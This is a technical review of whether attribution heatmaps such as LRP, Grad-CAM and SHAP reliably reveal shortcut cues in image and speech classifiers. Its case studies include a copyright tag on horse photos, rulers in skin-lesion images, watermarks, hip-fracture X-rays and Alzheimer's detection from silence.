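Pasted rulers lowered accuracy the most, although LRP gave rulers only about half the share it gave the patches. This doesn't prove that LRP was wrong, because a pasted ruler may cover part of the lesion, and accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes. The results also don't show what the shares should have been.

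Pahde and colleagues trusted the LRP heatmaps and used them to test whether further training had made the network ignore the cues. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) uses the share for the same purpose. That is reasonable if the heatmaps are right, but the share can't test the network and the heatmaps at the same time.

The share of relevance on a cue and the model's behaviour can also change independently. In one of Pahde's experiments, which used planted text as the cue, further training raised another network's accuracy on pictures with the text from 30.2% to 79.4%, but the share of relevance on the text only rose from 63.9% to 65.6%. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found the opposite with planted patches, backgrounds and colour casts. Training networks to keep their attribution on the object raised the attribution inside its outline by up to 14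 percentage points on average, but accuracy on pictures where the cue no longer predicted the label rose by at most 1.6 points. However, those networks had been trained to produce good-looking heatmaps, so the result may be weaker evidence about ordinary networks.

Even the region marked as the shortcut can be wrong. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) planted a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, in skin-lesion pictures. The heatmaps overlapped poorly with the marked area because the networks mostly used the circle's border. A person who marks a whole ruler may be marking much more than the model uses. Pahde and colleagues located natural cues with a version of LRP instead of marking them by hand, so the regions used to judge LRP came partly from LRP itself.

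### When the method found its own test case

A more basic problem is that people learned about the horse tag from LRP. If LRP highlights the tag again, this shows that the method is consistent, but not that it was right the first time.

The clearest example is the Bayesian version of LRP. Bykov and colleagues took it to confirm the Clever Hans effect because it highlighted the tag again. But they had trained a new network, and the earlier edits to horse pictures had tested a different one, so those edits could not establish that the new network relied on the tag.

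Using a second attribution method helps only if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Bykov and colleagues note that for one version of LRP, in a common type of network, a pixel's relevance is its value multiplied by its gradient. Agreement between that version of LRP and a gradient method therefore adds little independent evidence.

### How far does an edit to the image help?

Heatmaps aren't the only evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the horse tag, because removing and inserting the tag also changed the classifier's output. The result of an edit can even contradict a heatmap, as it did for the grey borders around ImageNet's mountain bikes.

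A well-controlled edit is independent evidence that a particular model relies on a particular cue, so the cue can then be used to test attribution methods. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) makes such checks easier by providing masks of natural spurious regions. Anyone can use the masks to corrupt those regions and measure how much accuracy their own model loses. The researchers had people judge five internal features for each of 232 ImageNet classes and made the masks from the features' activation maps.

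According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, the result of an edit depends on the size of the altered patches, what replaces them, and whether one measures the model's confidence in the predicted class or the true class. The choice of class can reverse the result. If a tag makes a model classify a car as a horse, removing the tag lowers the model's confidence in "horse", the predicted class, and may raise its confidence in "car", the true class.

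Researchers also tend to edit the regions a heatmap highlights. This can show that a highlighted region doesn't affect the prediction, but it can't reveal what the heatmap missed. Suppose the horse classifier also relied on the colour of the grass, and LRP didn't show this. Researchers would have no reason to edit the grass, and they would record the tag as the only shortcut. A better method that attributed the prediction to both the tag and the grass would then score lower than LRP.

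Finally, a test whose known answers come from editing inputs favours attribution methods that also edit inputs. Occlusion, for example, should do well when the known answer comes from covering parts of a picture.

### A second model that doesn't use the cue

A heatmap may highlight a ruler because the model relies on it, or because the attribution method tends to highlight anything with sharp edges. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) states that rulers in skin-lesion pictures attract both the classifier and the attribution method. It suppresses the rulers in its heatmaps before using them to outline lesions. This may give better outlines, but if the classifier does rely on rulers, the cleaned heatmap hides that reliance.

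A negative control can show whether a method highlights a cue because the model uses it or would highlight it anyway. Researchers train two models on the same task, one that uses the cue and one that doesn't, and compare their heatmaps on the same pictures. In an invented example where the cue is a tag in the picture, method A gives the tag 60% of the relevance in the model that uses it and 55% in the model that doesn't. Method B gives it 35% and 5%. Method A looks better on the first model alone, but method B is much better at telling the models apart.

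Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of comparison with a planted tag on X-rays. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) did so on a larger scale, with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of each, and in a third it was absent. Networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 on test pictures with the same correlation to 0.79 on test pictures where the watermark was equally common on both animals.

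The researchers then added the watermark to test pictures and applied five attribution methods, including LRP with the settings from the horse study. They divided the average attribution in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. Whether the picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%. All five methods highlighted the watermark even in networks trained on pictures without watermarks, and the maps resembled the output of an edge-detection filter that doesn't use the network.

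Part of that attribution may be correct. The networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse on pictures that had them (an AUC of 0.85 to 0.87, against 0.90 on pictures without them), so the watermark affected their output. The networks trained on the balanced version are a better control, because their AUC stayed at about 0.89 on every test set. But even these networks might use the watermarked pixels, for example to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath. Highlighting the watermark would then be correct in a sense, but it wouldn't help find shortcuts.

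Clark and colleagues conclude that people should re-examine earlier successes like the horse tag. That seems fair, but their result doesn't overturn the original finding. They tested convolutional networks, while the heatmap that highlighted the tag came from a Fisher vector classifier. In the original study, the deep network's heatmap did not highlight the tag, so LRP doesn't highlight lettering in every model.

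That pair of models is the best-known negative control with a natural cue, but the models differed in much more than their use of the tag. The same network before and after correction is a more closely matched pair. When Pahde and colleagues trained VGG-16 to ignore the coloured patches, the share of relevance on the patches fell from 45.5% to 14.3%. But the training penalised large gradients inside the patches, so this fall is close to what the training was designed to produce. Accuracy on pictures with a pasted patch rose only from 71.5% to 74.4%.

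Nauta's two skin-lesion classifiers, one trained with the coloured patches and one without, are a more suitable pair. But pasted patches affected even the classifier trained without them, so researchers need to measure a control model's reliance on the shortcut instead of assuming that it is zero.

### The shortcuts that nobody found

Even if every known case passed these tests, the collection would be a poor sample of shortcuts, because it contains only the ones people have found.

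Here is a calculation with invented numbers. A set of models has 50 shortcuts, of which 20 are conspicuous, like a tag in a corner, and 30 are diffuse, like a slight difference in contrast. People using heatmaps find 90% of the conspicuous shortcuts and 10% of the diffuse ones:

| Kind of shortcut | Existing | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Diffuse | 30 | 3 | 27 |
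| Total | 50 | 21 | 29 |

The true success rate is 21/50, or 42%. But nobody writes a paper about a shortcut they missed, so the published record contains only the 21 successes, and the success rate appears to be 100%.

Testing a new method on the same record only partly solves this. Suppose the new method also finds 90% of conspicuous shortcuts and 10% of diffuse ones, and its misses are unrelated to those of the old method. It should find 18 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 16.5 of the 21 recorded cases, or 79%. This is almost twice its true detection rate, because conspicuous shortcuts make up 86% of recorded cases but only 40% of all the shortcuts that exist.

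The real detection rates are unknown, but there are signs of such a selection effect. Achara and colleagues point out that most heatmap analyses go image by image and assume that people can see the cue. Clustering the heatmaps doesn't necessarily solve this problem. When *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* clustered the heatmaps of a melanoma network, images with the planted black circle formed a group, but images with rulers were scattered among the rest. The ruler images formed a group only when the researchers clustered relevance at a deeper layer. Delzer and Bender also found that clustering works poorly for complex features and very rare combinations of cue and label.

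Pahde and colleagues found another cue that clustering heatmaps missed, in a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their hands. They found it by examining what the network's internal features responded to. The X-rays are scaled so that all the hands appear about the same size, which makes the lead "L" marker look bigger beside a smaller hand. A network could therefore estimate age from the size of the marker. Rulers and lead markers are easy to see, so even obvious cues can be missing from the record.

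Some shortcuts in natural datasets were suspected or found without attribution methods, so they can be used to test those methods. Dermatologists suspected surgical ink before anyone made a heatmap, and researchers found the effect of chest drains by comparing groups of patients. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) therefore goes a little too far in arguing that natural datasets can't be used for direct evaluation at all because the shortcuts one wants to find are unknown by definition. But the argument is right about the overall success rate, which nobody can calculate without knowing how many shortcuts were missed. The known cases also provide little evidence about false alarms.

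### How comparisons of methods have used these cases

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) compared seven attribution methods on two networks and two collections of photographs. No method was best on every measure, though Grad-CAM and RISE, which covers random parts of the picture, did well on most. RISE came second of the seven, with 0.75, on a measure of whether the brightest point of the heatmap lies inside the object's bounding box, but last, with 0.217, on a measure of how much of the highlighted area lies inside the box.

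The study also compares two networks using pictures made by pasting objects into scenes. One network learned to name the object and the other to name the scene, so the object should matter more to the first. Of the methods tested on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the two networks in average attribution on the object, but the smallest difference in the object's share of all attribution. Its coarse maps spill over the object's edges, which lowers the object's share but not its average attribution. The choice of score can therefore reverse a method's ranking even with a control model.

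Clever Hans cases appear only after this ranking, in a demonstration of how to find shortcuts with Grad-CAM, and were not used to produce it. The researchers searched for pictures that the network classified with high confidence even though the brightest point of the heatmap lay outside the object. They found pictures where the network apparently predicted "person" from a horse or a motorbike, and "tennis racket" from a tennis court.

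A bright spot outside the box counts against the attribution method in the ranking, but the same kind of spot counts as evidence of a shortcut in the network in the demonstration. Li, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that either the method or the network could be responsible for a poor localisation score. To rule out bad heatmaps, they kept only pictures that passed a further test. They blurred each picture, restored its pixels in order of relevance, and checked that the network's confidence rose quickly. But they also show that this test can be erratic, since restoring a few extra pixels can raise the probability of "aeroplane" from almost 0 to almost 1.

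They did not erase the horse or the motorbike. Their best evidence is a photograph of a motorbike with nobody on it, which the network labelled "person". This supports the claim that the network used a shortcut without relying on a heatmap, but the example is hand-picked. The demonstration makes it plausible that Grad-CAM can help people find shortcuts, but it can't show that it does so better than the other six methods.

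In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) control the strength of the shortcut instead. Their method hides a concept, such as a smile, and records how much the model's output changes. They first tested it against answers that also came from hiding concepts, which they recognised might inflate their results. In a further experiment, they added a coloured block, a different colour for each class, to between 0% and 100% of the training pictures and trained a separate classifier at each level. The more common the block, the less a classifier needs the real content, so attributions to real concepts should shrink.

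Those attributions did shrink with the method's own scores. Their average size correlated with the classifiers' performance at 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for everyday scenes. The text and a table caption define "performance" differently, one as accuracy without the block and the other as the gap between accuracy without and with it, but both should fall as the block becomes more common. For an older method, TCAV, the correlations were 0.27 and −0.42.

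Unlike the horse tag, this design provides a series of models with known differences in how much they could use the cue. But the experiment measured attributions to concepts like smiles, not to the block itself. It therefore shows that the method can detect when a classifier stops using real content, but not that it would lead anyone to the block. A solid block in a fixed place is also an unusually conspicuous cue.

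### When does a natural case count as a known answer?

A natural cue can serve as a known answer if the test meets these conditions:

1. Somebody has shown that the exact model under test relies on the cue, using edits with a placebo or paired photographs, on many pictures that nobody chose for their heatmaps.
2. The evidence of reliance doesn't come from the attribution method under test or a close relative. Ideally, the cue also came to light some other way.
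3. People have marked the region without using a heatmap, and have checked which part of it affects the output.
4. There is a control model of the same design whose reliance on the cue is measurably weaker.
5. The expected result is one that the evidence supports. This will usually be that the cue gets more attribution in the reliant model than in the control, because the exact share is unknown.

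The horse tag only partly meets the second condition, because the edits are independent but LRP found the cue. It also falls short of the first and fourth conditions. Surgical ink has the strongest evidence that the classifier relies on the cue, but that classifier is a commercial product and has no matching control. The coloured patches come closest to meeting the conditions, because they have good evidence from edits and a second classifier that can serve as a control.

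## Do the successes extend to cues that are subtle, spread out or hard to name?

A person can point to a copyright tag, a coloured patch or a metal token. But the contrast of an X-ray is spread across the whole picture, and a slight blur is easy to overlook even for someone who suspects it. We can't judge from the known shortcuts how well heatmaps reveal such cues, because people mostly recorded the shortcuts they could recognise. Experiments with planted cues are more informative because the researchers choose how visible each cue is and can check which networks rely on it.

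### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues planted three cues in images: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays sorted by stage of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Only one class carried the cue during training. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They used their spurious score to separate networks that relied on a cue from normal ones.

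They drew heatmaps with four gradient-based methods. The first was the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the picture, Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a black image to the picture, and Guided Backprop discards negative values on the way back through the network. They compared heatmaps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. As a rule of thumb, they counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high.

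Their measure for known cues uses pictures with the cue and compares a reliant network's heatmap to an ideal map that highlights only the cue, so a high value is good. The "cause for concern" measure compares the heatmaps of reliant and normal networks on pictures without the cue. If the heatmaps look alike, someone who doesn't know about the cue and checks ordinary pictures will notice nothing. The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on pictures with the cue, and a variant compares the normal network's heatmap to the ideal map. High values are bad for both, because the normal network doesn't rely on the cue.

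For hand X-rays, the similarities to the ideal map were:

| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Normal network, shown the tag | Network that relies on the blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

All four methods did much better on the tag than on the blur, and the same was true for knees and dogs. Part of the gap may come from the measure. The ideal map for a tag is almost entirely black, while the ideal map for a blurred background is a large solid area. A speckled gradient map won't look much like the second, even if most of its attribution falls on the background. Another table in the appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur on hand X-rays. It seems to report the same comparison, and if so, one of the tables must be wrong.

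The false alarms are at least as worrying. For dogs, the plain gradient's map for the normal network had a similarity of 0.76 to the tag-only map, slightly higher than the 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag. Clark and colleagues later found much the same with watermarked images of cats and dogs.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps don't reveal a cue that the user doesn't know about. The Guided Backprop results support this, because the maps for networks that relied on the tag and for normal networks were fairly similar on pictures without the tag (0.64 to 0.75). For the other methods the similarity was 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by the researchers' rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But two normal networks trained from different starting points might differ just as much. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a user should have been suspicious of a similarity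 of 0.35.

### What people made of the explanations

The same study asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues and left the other group uninformed. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the most influential training pictures, scores from a concept method called TCAV, or only the classifier's predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that somebody has named in advance, such as floppy ears or a tag. The median ratings for classifiers that relied on a cue were:

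| What participants saw | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |

Only people who knew about possible cues and saw TCAV scores tended to reject classifiers that relied on a cue. Heatmaps were of some use, since people who saw them gave normal classifiers a median rating of 4 and cue-reliant ones a 3. But a 3 is neutral, and telling people what to look for didn't lower it. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

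### Can a program see what people can't?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these measures are hard to interpret and can't compare different types of explanation. In a toy example with simple shapes, they made perfect heatmaps and heatmaps of pure noise. The measure for known cues gave the perfect heatmaps 1.000 and the noise 0.965, so someone who saw only the noise score would think those heatmaps were excellent. The problem was probably smaller in the original study, where random images had a similarity close to zero, but the example shows why such scores need a baseline.

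Their alternative is to train a second classifier that receives a heatmap and guesses whether it came from a reliant network or a normal one. An accuracy of 50% means it found nothing useful. For each cue, they trained 100 reliant and 100 normal networks, used 70 of each to train the second classifier, and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30 of each. The pictures came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. The cues were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise added to every pixel.

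With heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, the second classifier's accuracy was:

| Cue | dSprites, all pictures | dSprites, other classes without the cue | 3dshapes, all pictures | 3dshapes, other classes without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The noise covers the whole picture, so these heatmaps did contain information about networks trained with a diffuse cue. It is less clear whether that information comes from showing the cue. Even a perfect heatmap has nothing to reveal when the cue is absent and the picture belongs to a class that never had it. As expected, accuracy on such pictures was 49.2% with the constructed perfect heatmaps. Yet on 3dshapes, the second classifier almost always identified from the real heatmaps which networks had been trained with the cue.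 It must have picked up some other trace of their training, which Cardozo and colleagues say people often can't see.

The researchers also knew each cue in advance. They trained a separate second classifier for each one, using heatmaps from networks they had made to rely on it. A hospital that wanted to check a network this way would have to guess the cue, plant it, and train many networks. Training the second classifier on heatmaps for squares and testing it on heatmaps for stripes would be closer to the problem people actually face. The reply therefore doesn't contradict the user study, because a heatmap can contain information that doesn't help the person looking at it.

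### Hard-to-see cues in bird photographs

Another weakness of planted cues is that the network may not need them. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* describes this problem in an earlier benchmark that put dogs and birds on telltale backgrounds. A network trained on those pictures could do well using only the animal or only the background, so nobody could say which one a heatmap should highlight. The paper avoids this problem by randomly assigning one of two labels to each photograph in a set of similar-looking birds, then adding a cue to every picture with one of the labels. Nothing else in the photographs could predict the label, so a network with high accuracy had to be using the cue.

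The experiment used five cues: a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a strip with shifted colours, and a strip with random pixels. Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. Almost all of the attribution for these networks should fall inside the altered area, but none of the five attribution methods consistently placed it there. The best was SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. These divide a prediction among features by averaging what each feature adds to different combinations of the others. On average, SHAP put 69% of the attribution inside altered areas that covered 40% of the picture, compared with 40% for a map of random numbers.

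The researchers also changed how visible each cue was, for example by varying the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP gave larger watermarks more attribution, but no other combination of method and cue showed a consistent trend, so the study doesn't establish that more visible cues are generally easier to find with heatmaps. Most of the methods were unreliable at every level of visibility. SHAP gave its most sensible results with watermarks, more so than any other combination, but it worked worst on the small ones that a person would be most likely to miss.

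The heatmaps often showed a watermark's presence better than its absence, even though the absence is just as informative when only one class has watermarks. This matters for cues that nobody would think to look for, because a person looking at a picture without the cue could be misled about why the network gave its answer.

All five cues, including the blur, had a known boundary. The same test wouldn't work for a cue that covers the whole image, because all the attribution would fall inside it however the method distributed it.

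### Scanners and hospital routine in hip X-rays

Researchers found most diffuse cues in real data using methods other than attribution. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York. They passed each X-ray through a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced the output to ten numbers, and trained simple classifiers on those numbers. The classifiers detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78, identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00, and identified priority orders with an AUC of 0.79.

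A model given only the hospital's routine data, such as the scanner, the department and the priority, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without the X-ray. The image classifier could therefore have done fairly well by recognising the circumstances of the scan.

To test this, the researchers changed which images were in the test set without altering the images themselves. For each X-ray with a fracture, they selected one without a fracture from a similar patient. A classifier should still work on these pairs if it detects broken bones, but not if it relies on the circumstances.

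| What the two groups had in common | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient data, including weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All patient data and the hospital's routine data | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the classifier did no better than guessing (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58), which is strong evidence that it depended on the patient and hospital variables. Heatmaps played no part in this finding, and it's hard to see how they could have, since no region of an X-ray corresponds to the urgency of the order.

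Matching can control only for variables that somebody recorded, and it can't show which of them mattered when many are matched at once. The study's last step balanced the scanner together with the department, the priority and the other routine data, so any of these could account for the final drop. Adebayo and colleagues therefore go beyond the evidence when they cite the study as showing that the network relied on the type of scanner.

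The classifier was also weak. Its images had been shrunk to 299 × 299 pixels, which may have erased many of the fractures, and ten numbers can hold little detail. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a hip-fracture network from Adelaide that first zooms in on the joint. That network's AUC was 0.99 before and after matching, although there were fewer variables to match on.

### Race and sex

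The hip study had a list of candidate cues. Researchers have also tested the obvious candidates for how networks predict a patient's race from medical scans, but none explains their success. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally assume to be impossible. On X-rays, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, including at hospitals that had supplied none of the training data.

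The heatmaps were somewhat informative here, but they didn't lead anyone to a feature that could be described in words. When the researchers covered the highlighted regions, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. So those regions probably mattered, and so did the rest of the image, though some of the fall may have come from the covering itself.

In other tests, removing any one square of a 3 × 3 grid from chest X-rays made little difference to how well networks recognised race, and in most cases a single square was almost as good as the whole image. Zech's network could likewise identify the source hospital from most regions alone. The race study also used a low-pass filter, which keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter, which does the opposite. Networks trained on high-pass images still recognised race when people could no longer recognise the anatomy, and networks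 trained on low-pass images still did so after heavy blurring. Even images of 4 × 4 pixels gave results slightly better than chance.

Gichoya and colleagues then tested possible explanations one at a time, which ruled out several simple ones but did not identify the right one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses alone reached 0.61 at most. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Neither removing bone-density information from the images nor restricting the data to one hospital location or one type of equipment had much effect on the networks.

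The task in these experiments was to predict race, so using information about race was not a shortcut. The experiments show that this information is available to a diagnostic network, but a separate test is needed to show that such a network relies on it.

Patient sex is a more tractable example. Networks can predict it from dermoscopic images of skin with an AUC of about 0.78 at hospitals that supplied no training data. Researchers who wanted to know how began by grouping the pictures by appearance, and saw that the group which the network mostly labelled "male" contained far more hair. They then gave the test pictures different weights so that hair was equally common in both sexes, and computed

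$$\text{share explained} = \frac{A - A_{\text{balanced}}}{A - 0.5},$$

where $A$ is the original AUC, $A_{\text{balanced}}$ is the AUC after weighting, and 0.5 is chance. Hair explained about 37%, which corresponds to a fall from 0.78 to roughly 0.68. Seven features together, including the patient's age, reddish skin and rulers, explained about 44%.

This method produces a number, whereas a heatmap would only highlight a patch of skin. However, weighting also balances anything that tends to occur with hair, so the 37% may include other cues. A search with several methods still left more than half of the performance unexplained.

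### Diagnosing patients from silence

Sound recordings offer a simple way to remove the valid evidence, because one can cut out the speech. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, did this with the Pitt corpus, a widely used collection in which people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people describe a picture. They became suspicious because models did much better on the original recordings than on cleaned-up versions that research competitions had used. So they trained a speech model on different parts of the recordings, before and after reducing the noise and evening out the volume:

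| Part of the recording | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.2% | 82% |
| Participant's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% |
| Silence | 98.9% | 63.1% |

The model did best without any speech. Its 63.1% accuracy after cleaning is probably no better than chance. The data came from 168 participants with Alzheimer's and 99 without, so a program that always answered "Alzheimer's" would be right about 63% of the time.

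Long pauses could be a real symptom, but Liu and colleagues joined the silent pieces together and didn't give the model their lengths. Silence from a Mandarin collection, prepared in the same way, gave an accuracy of only 57.3%. In another test, a model trained on participants' voices classified the participants from the interviewer's voice with 83.1% accuracy, so the cue was evidently present throughout the recording. The researchers found the problem without an attribution method. They attribute the cue to background noise and other recording conditions, but their cleaning changed both the noise and the volume, so it can't separate their effects.

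*All I Hear is Noise* extended the test to five other collections in 2026. The table shows the results for one of its three sets of sound features, as F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms and have a maximum of 1:

| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
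| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The abstract's claim that silence frequently matches or beats full audio across all the datasets is too broad. On the original MDVR-KCL recordings, silence did clearly worse than full audio with all three sets of features. The depression result is also less striking than it looks, because about three quarters of the participants weren't depressed and a program that labelled everyone healthy would score about 0.66. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a test set made up of a fifth of them contains three people. The evidence for a shortcut in these collections is suggestive, but much weaker than in the Pitt corpus.

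The audit did use an attribution method, Shapley values, which showed that loudness mattered most for TORGO. Loudness could be a legitimate cue in speech, since dysarthria affects the volume of a person's voice, but it could also reflect the distance to the microphone. The researchers made all the recordings equally loud and trained new classifiers. The score for silence was 0.92, compared with 0.90 before. The attribution may have been right about the original classifier, but removing the differences in loudness didn't remove the problem, because the silence contained other cues that worked just as well.

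### Where, but not what

Suppose a heatmap for a pneumonia network is bright over the right lung. The network may have detected an infection there, or it may have detected the high contrast of one hospital's images or the grain that a particular scanner adds, which are present in the lung as much as anywhere else. The heatmap can't distinguish these possibilities because it has only one number for each pixel, and every pixel is part of many patterns.

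With LRP, one can write this down. Let $R_{p,k}$ be the relevance that reaches pixel $p$ through feature $k$ of some intermediate layer. The heatmap shows only the total,

$$R_p = \sum_k R_{p,k}.$$

In an invented example, one network assigns the lung region a relevance of 0.7 through a feature that responds to signs of infection and 0.1 through a feature that responds to image grain. In a second network, the two amounts are swapped. The lung's total is 0.8 in both heatmaps, although the second network would probably fail once the hospital bought a new scanner.

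A copyright tag largely avoids this problem because it sits in a corner with nothing else of interest, so people can see it once they know where to look. A diffuse cue overlaps with the valid evidence, so the heatmap may highlight exactly the areas a doctor would hope to see. Subtracting the average can hide a diffuse cue completely, as in Zech's heatmaps of the metal token.

Splitting the total into parts helps, as it did when Kauffmann and colleagues divided an anomaly score among frequencies. But they had to choose frequency as the basis for the split, and splitting by frequency wouldn't have separated infection from other patterns of the same size.

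### Showing the change, or naming the concept

Counterfactual images show more directly which features affect a network's answer. A program alters a picture, keeping it realistic, until the network changes its answer, and a person then looks at what changed. The researchers who studied patient sex in skin images generated 1,000 pairs of original and altered images. Besides hair, they noticed differences in redness, pigmentation, rulers, stickers and the gel used during the examination. A heatmap would have had trouble showing that redness mattered, because it could only have highlighted the skin.

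Seeing a difference in the pairs still didn't prove it mattered. Pigmentation, stickers and gel explained almost none of the network's performance on the test images, and only two of those images had a sticker. The generator also failed to produce a usable pair from about 60% of its starting points. A generator can also change several features at once, a problem *RadEdit* tries to reduce. For a cue like race in X-rays, the altered picture may contain nothing a person could recognise.

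TCAV tests whether a model relies on a concept that the user has named. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, it detected reliance on the tag and the stripe when they tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It struggled with the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores didn't indicate a problem. They also looked at a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

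More recent methods loosen some of these requirements. Tokas and colleagues' 2026 concept scores can show that valid features have lost influence, but not what has replaced them. OSCAR, the 2025 method that compares three networks, needs labels for a suspected attribute but not a visible cue. Many hospitals record patients' race, so such a comparison could provide evidence on whether a diagnostic network relies on it, even if nobody can identify what the network detects in the image.
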